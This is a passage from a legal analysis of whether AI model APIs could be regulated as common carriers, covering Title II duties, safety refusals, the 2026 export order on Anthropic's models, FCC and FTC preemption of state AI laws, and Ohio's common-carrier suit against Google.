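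Private deals would be riskier. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal tool that uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal tools, though they offer no evidence that it has done so. If OpenAI were a carrier and gave Harvey faster answers that its competitors couldn't buy, those competitors would have a strong case under section 202.

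It is less clear how Title II would treat a provider that favoured its own product. Section 202 forbids undue preference to any "person", and the provider's own coding tool isn't obviously a separate person or a customer. Computer II avoided this problem by requiring separate subsidiaries, which had to buy transmission like anyone else. Without such a rule, the maker of a rival tool might do better to argue under section 201 that the favouritism is an unreasonable practice.

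Many providers' terms also forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model. Because this term applies to every customer, it is hard to challenge as discrimination, and a customer would again rely on section 201. Telephone law weighs against restrictions of this kind. In 1956 the D.C. Circuit rejected AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep calls private, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them and didn't harm the public. A telephone company could hardly have forbidden its customers to discuss starting a rival telephone company over its lines. Section 215 also requires the FCC to examine carriers' contracts that stop a customer from dealing with another carrier.

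The provider can fairly answer that training on a model's output can copy much of what makes the model valuable, while a telephone call doesn't copy the network. The FCC could reasonably accept this. A wider term that stopped customers from building any competing *product* would be harder to defend, since it would cover coding tools that use the model without imitating it.

### Safety refusals, bans and staged release

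If an API were carriage, a model that refused to write malicious code would be like an operator who refused to send a telegram. The provider could still refuse clearly unlawful requests, because carriers don't have to help criminals. Federal law requires a telephone company to cut off a customer once the police notify it in writing that the line is being used for illegal gambling, and the FCC's net neutrality rules protected only lawful traffic. Section 201 requires carriers to provide service upon "reasonable request," which leaves some room to refuse other requests as well.

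Requests that are lawful but risky would cause most disputes. A question about a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the person trying to fix it. Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad. A filter that treats everyone alike doesn't discriminate between customers, but a blocked customer could still call it an unreasonable practice. Anthropic could answer with its testing record. By its account, the company, experts from two governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

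Filters with that kind of evidence behind them would probably survive. The law would still push providers to loosen them, because a customer could complain about a wrongful refusal, but nobody could use section 201 to complain that the model had answered a dangerous question. Common carriage exists largely to stop carriers from refusing lawful businesses because they dislike the trade, so a provider would also find it much harder to turn away, for example, a gambling company or a gun seller on those grounds.

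A provider could defend bans on individual users if it kept evidence of misuse and applied the same rule to everyone, but it could not defend a ban on a rival. In January 2026, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic restricted xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was Cursor's customer, but section 202 protects "any particular person", so xAI, as well as Cursor, might have been able to complain.

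A provider could ask all its customers for identification, as long as it had a good reason. It could also give vetted security researchers more permissive access than other customers. The D.C. Circuit's treatment of negotiated deals suggests that such a programme would have to be open to anyone who met its conditions.

Staged release fits Title II well because a provider that gives a new model only to a few chosen partners isn't yet serving the public. Title II's duties would begin when the model went on general sale. This would protect cautious launches, but a provider that wanted to choose its customers could also keep its best model in limited release indefinitely, which might leave the public with the second-best one.

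### When the government restricts access

The largest access dispute of 2026 began with a US government order to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reported that Anthropic received the order on June 12, three days after Fable 5's public launch. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

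Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 30 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

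Title II would not have kept Fable 5 available. It imposes duties on carriers but gives customers no claim against the Commerce Department, and obeying a federal order is about as good a reason for refusing service as a carrier can have. Anthropic might have needed the FCC's permission to withdraw the models, but the FCC can authorise an emergency withdrawal under section 214.

Nationality would be harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, a carrier could obey a similar order by turning away only foreigners. If it kept doing so after the order ended, it would be refusing a group whose business it normally accepts, which a carrier can't do under *Orloff*. Anthropic switched off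 the models for everyone, which caused more disruption but was easier to defend as equal treatment.

A government request would give a carrier a weaker defense for refusing service than an order would. If OpenAI were a carrier and had limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, a rejected customer could argue that OpenAI was not compelled to refuse. OpenAI would have to show that the limit was reasonable in itself or that it had not yet offered the model to the public.

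### FCC fines after June 2026

The Supreme Court has just examined the process the FCC uses to fine carriers. After news reports in 2018 that outsiders had misused mobile customers' location data, the FCC found that four carriers had broken section 222. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). AT&T and Verizon paid, then argued that the FCC had violated their constitutional right to a jury trial.

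In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.*, decided 8–1 on June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's process for fining carriers because the fines are not binding. A carrier that doesn't pay owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. Justice Thomas agreed about the right to a jury but dissented because he wanted refunds for the carriers, which had believed they had to pay.

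The Congressional Research Service thinks that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. Model providers would have a special reason to do so, because they could argue again at trial that the API is an information service. A provider might still pay to protect its reputation or to avoid a long dispute with its regulator.

The ruling concerns fines, but a firm whose account was closed mostly wants the account back. The FCC can also order a carrier to change its conduct, and either the agency or the injured customer can ask a court to enforce that order.

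### The regulator that would leave

Reclassification would also remove the API from the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive conduct and unfair competition in most industries. The FTC Act exempts "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce" (WSGR Data Advisor, 2018). The extent of this exemption was uncertain until the FTC sued AT&T for slowing down customers on unlimited mobile data plans who used a lot of data. Mobile data was not a common-carrier service at the time, but AT&T argued that the FTC had no authority over the company because it also sold telephone calls, which were.

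A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2016. According to Inside Privacy, both the FTC and the FCC saw that this ruling could leave a gap in which neither could police much of what telecommunications companies do. The full court reversed the panel in February 2018, holding in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* that the exemption depends on the activity, so a company is exempt only to the extent that it provides common-carrier services. The court also held that the FCC's reclassification of mobile data in 2015, after the FTC sued, didn't take away the FTC's power over AT&T's earlier conduct.

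Under that reading, if a model provider became a carrier for its API, the FTC would keep its power over the provider's other products, but its 2026 policy statement on AI could no longer guide enforcement against the API. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that the FTC could use its authority over unfair competition to write a neutrality rule for model providers. Reclassification would rule that out for the service they have in mind.

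The Justice Department and private companies could still bring antitrust suits, although regulation can weaken those suits too. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that Verizon had given a rival poor access to its network, partly because the FCC was already supervising that access.

Moving from FTC to FCC oversight might not leave customers worse off. The FCC can treat deceptive marketing as an unreasonable practice under section 201, and Title II imposes a general duty to serve, which the FTC Act does not. But jurisdiction would depend on the product rather than the conduct. If a provider made the same false claim about a model's safety to its chatbot subscribers and to firms using its API, the FTC would handle the claim to the subscribers and the FCC would handle the claim to the firms.

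## What the FCC can do if AI is an information service

A hosted AI API is probably an information service. If so, its provider has no Title II duties and the FCC has only ancillary authority over it. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has been testing how much the FCC can do under that classification. The administration wants to override state AI laws, not to make model providers serve everyone, but whether it succeeds also depends largely on how AI is classified.

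### From the Action Plan to the executive order

Spiwak notes in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and nearly 145 became law. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told the FCC to consider whether such laws interfere with the agency's work, but didn't say which part of the Communications Act the FCC should use. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, looked to sections 253 and 332, which limit state and local regulation of telephone companies.

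On September 30 the FCC adopted two notices about state and local obstacles to building networks, one for fixed lines and one for wireless. Most of the questions concern permits, delays and fees. The fixed-line notice, *Build America* (2025), has one sentence on whether state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit telecommunications service. In the wireless notice, the FCC raised the possibility that such laws stop companies from providing "covered service using AI technologies", a passage quoted in *Reply Comments* (2026) by California and other states.

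The FCC only requested information in the fixed-line notice, while it proposed rules in the wireless one. But it claimed in the fixed-line notice that it can, on its own initiative, declare a whole category of state law inconsistent with section 253, so this inquiry could still lead to a ruling.

President Trump went further on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones. The FCC's chairman then has 90 days from publication to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws.

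The two notices concern network operators that use AI. The disclosure standard would apply to AI models, and so to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump cited statutes for the tasks he gave to Commerce and the FTC, but none for the FCC's task.

### What section 253 protects

Under section 253(a), no state or local law may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company's ability to provide a "telecommunications service". The FCC has held since 1997 that a law does this if it materially inhibits a company's ability to compete. States may keep competitively neutral rules that they need to protect consumers, public safety or universal service, and cities may manage their streets and charge companies fairly for using them.

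Section 332 similarly limits state and local regulation of mobile service. It stops local governments from effectively prohibiting service through their decisions about where antennas may go, and it bars states from regulating mobile carriers' prices or entry into the market. As Spiwak points out, it leaves the "other terms and conditions" of mobile service to the states.

Neither section protects an information service. If a state required every company that sells access to a large model to publish its safety tests, the law might cost the email firm's API provider a lot of money, but it wouldn't stop anyone from offering telephone service. Section 253 would protect the provider only if the API were a telecommunications service. The administration would therefore have its strongest case against state AI laws if model providers were common carriers, a status the providers probably very much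 want to avoid.

Section 253 no longer protects broadband directly either, because broadband companies persuaded the Sixth Circuit that broadband is an information service. It still protects the telephone and business data services that run over the same lines, and the industry's argument about AI starts from that protection.

### When a carrier uses AI

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of competitive network companies, argued that section 253 reaches some state AI laws. Carriers use AI to direct traffic, predict breakdowns, detect fraud and block robocalls. INCOMPAS said that a state law restricting these tools would make it materially harder to provide or improve telephone service. It added that the fibre carrying AI traffic often carries telecommunications too, and the FCC has held that section 253 covers such shared lines. It also said that differing state laws would make demand for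 AI harder to predict and so discourage companies from building networks.

The US Chamber of Commerce supported the inquiry in comments by Crenshaw (2025). Arizona and other states quoted the Chamber as listing AI uses that ranged from network management and troubleshooting to customer service.

INCOMPAS's point about network tools is sound in principle, but it named no state law that restricts them. It cited California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, and a New York City rule requiring independent bias audits of hiring software, but neither regulates how a carrier runs its network. Its examples of AI conditions on building permits were ones that states might impose in future, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that the mere possibility of a prohibition isn't enough. The argument about demand is far too broad, since any law that made an online business less profitable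 would reduce the traffic on somebody's fibre.

In December 2025, 23 attorneys general told the FCC that AI is an information service and that section 253 doesn't cover it. They described AI technologies as "users of telecommunications" that don't threaten the building of telecommunications infrastructure. They complained that neither the FCC nor its supporters had defined AI. If the use of AI were enough for preemption, they wrote, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. The state laws they wanted to protect cover matters such as deepfakes, rent-setting software and consumer scams. Nineteen states opposed the wireless notice in January 2026.

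This is a good answer to a broad ruling, but it doesn't fully answer INCOMPAS. Section 253 concerns a state law's effect on telephone service, whatever tool the law restricts, so the classification of AI doesn't matter when a carrier uses AI to run its network. If a state required a person to approve every blocked call, a carrier might well show that it could no longer protect its customers from robocalls. The FCC could then override the law, but only "to the extent necessary", and the state could defend the law as a neutral consumer protection. Even if the carrier won, a model provider selling to the email firm would still have to obey the law.

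Spiwak, who heads the policy research group Phoenix Center, wants one national framework for AI but thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed this way. He cites disputes over cities that wanted to sell telephone or broadband service. In 2001 the FCC reluctantly ruled that section 253 didn't let it override a Missouri law that kept cities out of the telephone business. The Supreme Court agreed in 2004, because Congress hadn't clearly given the FCC that power. In 2015 the FCC relied on a different section of the 1996 Act to override state limits on city broadband, but the Sixth Circuit struck down its order the next year.

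Those cases concerned a state's control over its own cities. Courts are especially careful to protect that control, so the cases are weaker precedents for disputes over state laws that regulate private companies. The attorneys general still rely on the cases' requirement of a clear statement from Congress. They also invoke the major questions doctrine, which would be a serious obstacle to any ruling that preempted state AI laws in general.

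### Preempting without regulating

More simply, the FCC could declare AI an information service, announce a federal policy of not regulating such services, and tell the states not to regulate them either. Spiwak calls this "preemption by nonregulation" and traces it to the Pulver order of 2004, in which the FCC said that state regulation of Free World Dialup would conflict with its hands-off policy.

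The FCC used the method on a much larger scale in 2018. When it moved broadband back to Title I, it also barred states from adopting the net neutrality rules it had just repealed, or any stricter ones. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the reclassification but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, 2–1.

The FCC had argued that state rules inevitably interfere with federal policy because a broadband connection's in-state traffic can't be separated from its interstate traffic. The court replied that this could matter only if the FCC had authority over broadband. The FCC had given up its Title II authority by reclassifying the service, and it hadn't shown that any other part of the Act gave it the power to preempt. The court held that where the FCC can't regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

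Judge Stephen Williams dissented because he thought the FCC's choice of light regulation would mean little if every state could undo it. That fairly describes what happened in practice, because the federal decision not to regulate left states free to do so. The Ninth Circuit let California enforce its own net neutrality law in 2022, and in 2024 the Second Circuit upheld a New York law requiring broadband companies to offer cheap plans to poor households.

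*Mozilla* is a direct obstacle to the same approach for AI. The attorneys general quoted it to the FCC. A state could challenge an FCC order on AI in the D.C. Circuit, although a lottery might send the case elsewhere if other challengers filed in different courts.

The best authority on the other side is a 2018 decision by the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states in the middle of the country. The court held that Minnesota couldn't apply its telephone regulations to Charter's internet-based calls, because the calls were an information service and any state regulation of such a service conflicts with the federal policy of nonregulation. A model provider sued under a Minnesota AI law could cite this decision even if the FCC had taken no action.

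Taken literally, though, the decision would exempt every online business from every state law aimed at it, so a court would probably try to limit the decision to telephone-style regulation. When the Supreme Court declined to hear Minnesota's appeal in 2019, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of not regulating counts as federal law that can override state law.

*Mozilla* still allows a narrower kind of preemption, in which a court finds that a particular state law conflicts with a valid federal rule. The executive order's disclosure standard would work this way. The FCC would first regulate AI models and then displace the state laws that conflict with its rule. This approach avoids the FCC's 2018 mistake, but it requires the FCC to have some authority over AI models.

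### Ancillary authority

The FCC has no express power over AI models, so it would need ancillary authority to regulate them. The D.C. Circuit set out the modern test in *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005). The regulated subject must fall within the FCC's general jurisdiction under Title I, which covers communication by wire and radio, and the rule must be reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress gave the agency.

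That case concerned the "broadcast flag", a code that television stations could add to a digital programme to limit copying. The FCC had required makers of digital televisions and similar equipment to include technology that enforced these limits. The court struck the rule down because the code took effect only after the broadcast had arrived. The FCC could regulate receivers as part of a transmission, but not what they did with a programme afterwards.

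Much of what a state AI law covers happens outside any transmission. A provider trains and tests its model before a customer sends a request, and it computes the reply after the request arrives. The FCC could answer that the request and reply travel by wire, and that in 1980 it claimed ancillary authority over enhanced services, including time-sharing. This is a reasonable argument for rules about sending prompts and replies, but it doesn't easily extend to rules about reporting how the provider trained the model.

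The FCC failed the second condition in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). Comcast had interfered with its broadband subscribers' file-sharing programs, and in 2008 the FCC ruled that this was unlawful. Comcast conceded that its service fell within the FCC's general jurisdiction, but argued that the ruling wasn't tied to any duty Congress had assigned to the FCC. The FCC relied mainly on passages in which Congress declared a national policy on the internet. The D.C. Circuit held that a statement of policy doesn't grant power and that the FCC must tie its ancillary authority to a specific responsibility.

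The FCC would be in a weaker position with AI models. The policy in favour of a single national standard comes from the president, and an executive order can't give an agency a responsibility that Congress hasn't. The order requires agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law.

Courts have upheld the FCC's use of ancillary authority where an unregulated business threatened a regulated one. INCOMPAS cited the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Southwestern Cable*, which let the FCC restrict cable systems to protect its regulation of local television stations. To use this precedent, the FCC would need to show that AI models, or state laws about them, endanger something it is responsible for, such as the telephone network. INCOMPAS proposed ancillary authority only as a backstop for network building and warned the FCC to tie it to concrete duties. It said that its proposals wouldn't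 regulate AI models "writ large".

The FCC's best precedent for the executive order is probably its disclosure rule for broadband. After the 2018 reclassification, the FCC still required broadband companies to publish their prices, performance and methods of managing traffic. In *Mozilla*, the court upheld this rule under section 257, in which Congress told the FCC to identify barriers that keep small businesses out of telecommunications and information services. The FCC could argue that small software firms need to know how a model behaves before building on it, just as a new website needs to know how broadband companies will treat its traffic.

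The argument has some force because section 257 mentions information services. But the broadband disclosures were about transmission, and the D.C. Circuit approved them when courts still deferred to the FCC. Section 257 also directs the FCC to remove barriers by using powers found elsewhere in the Act, so the FCC would still have to identify those powers. A court interpreting the section without deferring to the FCC might allow it to ask model providers for information about markets it has to report on. Using the section to override state safety and discrimination laws would be much harder.

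The FCC has direct authority over some uses of AI. A 1991 law restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. The dental practice's voice agent could therefore fall under FCC rules when it calls patients, although the model behind it is an information service. This authority comes from a law about telephone calls, so it doesn't extend to the email firm's API.

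### The FTC's route

The executive order also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive conduct preempts state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". In response, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July 2026. Unlike the FCC, the FTC already has authority over model providers, as long as their services are not common carriage. Classifying AI as an information service therefore supports the FTC's claim to authority while weakening the FCC's.

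According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC's theory starts from what companies have told users, openly or by implication. Users expect a model to pursue the aims they give it, so a company that secretly trains the model to serve some other aim, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology aren't deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it does, but a line buried in its terms of service may not be enough.

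The FTC applied this theory to Colorado, whose AI law the executive order had criticised for banning "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 with a narrower one centred on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The FTC thought that even the new version might make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, and that this could lead the companies to distort their models' answers. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

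It is hard to show that Colorado's law conflicts with the ban on deception. The two would clearly conflict if Colorado required a company to mislead its users, but a company that adjusts its model to avoid discrimination can usually comply with both laws by telling users about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter thinks the FTC might answer that the Colorado law is an obstacle to federal policy because companies will find such adjustments hard to disclose fully. That is a weaker ground for preemption than a direct contradiction, and the court would not defer to the FTC's view. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group usually wary of regulation, told the FTC that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

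A policy statement is also guidance and does not itself change the law. It would mainly tell companies how the FTC intends to bring cases. In joint comments with other groups, EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation, objected that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate, and that it can't displace state laws that Congress has left in place.

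### Where each proceeding stands

| Step | Original timetable | Latest known position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCC inquiry on fixed lines | Replies due December 17, 2025 | No record of a ruling on state AI laws |
| FCC wireless proposal | States replied on January 15, 2026 | No record of a ruling on state AI laws |
| Commerce Department's evaluation of state laws | Due March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24; no later record of publication |
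| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | Due within 90 days of Commerce's publication | No record that the FCC opened it |
| FTC policy statement | Due March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; comments closed July 31; no record of a final version |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), the last firm report on the Commerce evaluation, said on April 24 that the department still hadn't delivered it. A couple of minor websites had said that Commerce published it on March 11, but the later Axios report contradicts them. The absence of news since April suggests that Commerce still hasn't published it, though this is weaker evidence than a statement from either agency. If Commerce never published its evaluation, the FCC hasn't missed its own 90-day deadline, because the 90 days haven't started.

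The administration has also asked Congress for a law that would preempt state AI rules, and in March it sent a four-page list of priorities. Spiwak thinks legislation is the only reliable route. Congress could give the FCC the clear authority it lacks, or preempt the state laws itself.

The states have kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the executive order. If the FCC can't displace a state law about a model's safety or fairness, it would have similar trouble displacing one that required the provider to serve the email firm. The firm would then have reason to check what state law already requires of businesses that serve the public.

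## Whether model providers are common carriers at common law

State courts can impose a duty to serve without a statute, because common carriage is older than the Communications Act. *Off the Rails*, Ray's 2024 history of the doctrine, notes that customers wrongly turned away by a common carrier can sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, even if no legislature has acted. The email firm could therefore ask a state court to declare its provider a common carrier, even though federal law classifies the API as an information service.

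A model provider's federal classification doesn't settle whether it is a common carrier under state common law. The Act limits when a telecommunications company counts as a common carrier "under this chapter", which means under the Act. The provider would answer that Congress meant to leave information services unregulated and that a state duty would undo that choice. The Eighth Circuit's decision on Charter's internet calls would help the provider, and *Mozilla* would help the firm. But the firm would first have to show that the provider meets the common-law test for a common carrier, and courts and scholars disagree about what that test is.

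### Holding out to serve everyone

The most influential modern test of common carrier status comes from two cases the D.C. Circuit decided in early 1976. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents state utility regulators, brought both cases against the FCC. Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote both opinions and drew the test from the common law.

The January case concerned companies that planned to sell radio dispatch services, such as those taxi firms use to direct drivers. The FCC had exempted these companies from common-carrier regulation. Wilkey held that a common carrier offers to serve, without distinction, anyone who can use its service. It can offer a service so specialised that few people want it, and it can turn away business of a type it doesn't normally accept, or any business once it is full. But a company that makes "individualized decisions,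 in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal" isn't a common carrier.

Wilkey upheld the exemption because he expected the dispatch companies to sign long contracts with customers they had chosen for compatibility with others on the system. He warned that the result could change if the companies behaved like common carriers in practice. He also said the FCC could not grant or withhold common carrier status to suit its regulatory goals.

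A month later, in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, Wilkey (1976) applied the test to cable companies. The FCC had told them to lease some capacity on a first-come, first-served basis, and some customers would use it for two-way data. He held that this leasing was common carriage even though cable companies weren't common carriers in general, because a company can be a carrier for one activity and not for another. Lower rates for non-commercial users didn't change his conclusion.

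A self-service API fits this test well because the provider posts its prices, and nobody there considered whether the email firm would make a good customer.

Model providers' usage policies forbid some uses, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer their APIs only in listed countries. A provider that applies such restrictions equally to everyone can still be a common carrier, since a carrier can define the type of business it accepts. A railway that refuses all explosives, for example, is still a common carrier. Negotiated contracts point towards private carriage, but only for the customers who have them. A provider could therefore be a common carrier for its self-service accounts and a private carrier for companies that negotiate their contracts.

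Under Wilkey's test, a provider's best argument against common carrier status may be that its model makes individualised decisions, because it assesses each request by its content and may decline one while answering another that looks much the same. But those decisions concern what the model will write for a customer whom the provider has already accepted, and refusals are probably a small share of all responses. Volokh (2021), in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, thought that social media companies came close to the traditional definition of a common carrier because they make individual decisions about only a tiny fraction of users and posts.

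Providers' terms usually reserve a broad right to close accounts. If such a clause were enough to make a provider a private carrier, any telephone company could escape its duties by adding one. Volokh notes that a carrier may have to serve people it has publicly said it wants to exclude, and Wilkey held that the practice of serving everyone alike is what makes a business a common carrier. But a provider could change its practice by making every customer apply and negotiate. It would then have a good claim to be a private carrier, but it would lose many sales. Small customers like the email firm would suffer most, because large ones already negotiate.

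### Ohio's suit against Google

A common carrier must carry something as well as serve everyone. In his February opinion, Wilkey required that customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing". The email firm's lawyer might cite his remark that a two-way service qualifies if the customer, "explicitly or implicitly", determines the transmission or content of the return message. The lawyer could argue that the firm causes each reply and that its instructions shape the wording. But Wilkey was discussing simple signals that customers would send back through a cable system, whereas the firm neither writes nor sends the reply.

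State judges have since considered a service that more closely resembles an AI model. In June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier under Ohio common law. He complained that Google ranked results for its own profit instead of by usefulness. The trial court let the case go ahead in 2022, but in August 2025 Judge James Schuck ruled for Google without a trial. Goldman (2025), in *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*, recounts that Schuck found Google makes its own product, a results page "compiled anew" for each user. Yost appealed two weeks later, arguing in the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Appeals Ruling in Google Common Carrier Case* (2025) that consumers suffer when one company can "stack the deck".

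Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in April 2026, the presiding judge, Andrew King, noted that ChatGPT and Gemini also answer users' queries and wondered whether a win for Yost could open their makers to regulation.

On June 8 King and two colleagues ruled that Google is not a common carrier. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Under Ohio law, a common carrier must transport people or other people's property and hold itself out as willing to serve everyone alike. The judges accepted that a query consists of the user's own words. But King wrote, "Traditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport," and Google creates a new results page by consulting its own indexes, then ranking and filtering what it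 finds.

The same reasoning is stronger against an AI customer, because a model composes its reply, whereas a page of search results consists largely of links to other people's work. It also resembles the federal definition of telecommunications, so the email firm would probably lose in state court for much the same reason it would lose under the 1996 Act. A relay that delivered messages between AI agents unaltered would be far more likely to qualify as a common carrier.

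The rest of the ruling is less useful to model providers. The judges held that Google doesn't serve the public in the way a common carrier does, partly because searching is free. Courts traditionally reviewed whether a carrier's rates were reasonable, and Google charged searchers no rate to review. Any duty would have had to govern the content and order of the search results. The email firm, however, pays a posted price per token and wants only to have its account restored. A court could order the provider to serve the firm at that price without regulating what the model writes.

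The judges also suggested, without deciding, that federal law might preempt a state ruling that made a search engine a common carrier, because the FCC has long distinguished information services from common carriage. Their opinion has little binding force outside one Ohio appellate district, but a federal court in Virginia had rejected a similar claim about Google Search earlier in 2026. Yost has since left office. In *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman guessed that Yost's old office wouldn't pursue the case and half-jokingly predicted a second round of lawsuits over AI answers.

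### Market power and the public interest

Yost sued two months after Justice Thomas wrote an opinion in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ.* (Thomas, 2021). The case concerned Donald Trump's practice of blocking critics on Twitter, and by April 2021 it was moot because Trump had left office. Thomas agreed that the Supreme Court should end the case, but he wrote separately about the power of the platforms. He noted that Twitter, which had by then removed Trump, reserved the right to remove anyone "at any time for any or no reason".

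Thomas suggested that older limits on a company's right to exclude people might help, chiefly common carriage. He acknowledged that authorities disagree about what justifies it. Some scholars require substantial market power, while others think it is enough for a company to hold itself out as open to the public. The Supreme Court had once approved such regulation for any business that had become a matter of "public concern".

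Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted in ABA Journal's *Can Congress stop Twitter from blocking users?*, that the similarities between platforms and carriers "may give legislators strong arguments" for regulating the platforms. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* pointed out that he wasn't arguing that platforms in general already were common carriers. Yost asked a court for the result that Thomas had mostly left to legislatures.

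The idea of a business "affected with a public interest" comes from *Munn v. Illinois* (1876). Illinois had capped what Chicago warehouses could charge for storing grain, and the owners argued that the cap took their property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld it because the warehouses had become a matter of public consequence. A hosted AI model could easily qualify on that basis, but so could a supermarket. Thomas called the idea "hardly helpful" because it covers so many businesses. The Ohio judges added that *Munn* explains why a legislature may regulate a business but doesn't let a court make the business a common carrier on its own authority. Legislatures have rarely needed *Munn* since 1934, when the Supreme Court let New York set the price of milk without asking whether dairies belonged to a special class of business.

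Market power is a poor guide to who has been a common carrier, though it deserves consideration because it is why most people worry about AI providers. Volokh notes that mobile telephone companies compete hard and are still common carriers. Yoo rejects monopoly power as a criterion in *What's In a Name?* (2023) and accepts only holding out. The Ohio judges said that neither Google's ubiquity nor its market share justified a new duty.

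Even if a court did consider market power, the evidence on model providers is mixed. In the Menlo Ventures estimate, three companies together received most of the spending on model APIs, but none received a majority. The estimate covers only API spending, so it leaves out companies' use of open-weight models on their own machines.

How easily a customer can switch depends on what it uses the model for. The email firm would have to rewrite its instructions and test them on another model, but many models can draft a polite reply, and several hosting companies would compete to run an open-weight one for it. Windsurf, which lost users when it lost access to Claude, was in a worse position. Anthropic might therefore have had market power over coding tools and none over the email firm, though it sold both the same model. Antitrust law can deal with that difference because it looks at particular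 markets, whereas common-carrier status would apply to the whole service.

### What the label would do

Scholars who have studied the platform cases disagree about whether calling a company a common carrier changes anything.

Ray thinks the common carrier label changes a great deal because it brings enforceable duties. He therefore wants courts to apply it as narrowly as judges did before *Munn*, when two kinds of business had to serve everyone. The first kind offered to carry people or physical goods, or to lodge travellers, and the law protected customers who had to trust strangers with their lives and belongings. The second kind used a privilege that only the state could grant, such as a legal monopoly or the power to run lines across other people's land, and owed the public something in return. Railways belonged to both groups. Ray puts telegraph, telephone and broadband companies in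 the second group and social media companies in neither.

Model providers probably also belong in neither group. They carry no goods, and they reach their customers over lines that other companies own. Ray counts public funding as a state privilege, but subsidies for data centres probably don't make a provider a common carrier. Governments also subsidise car factories, and few people would say that this obliges car makers to sell to everyone. A legal monopoly would be a stronger reason to treat a provider as a common carrier.

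Volokh makes the more limited claim that common carriage is a useful analogy for legislators. He doesn't argue that social media companies are common carriers under existing law. A telephone company can't cancel the Ku Klux Klan's number over the Klan's views, and he thinks a legislature could plausibly apply a similar rule to a platform that hosts posts for people who choose to read them. He wouldn't extend the rule to posts that the platform recommends, because recommending them is the platform's own choice.

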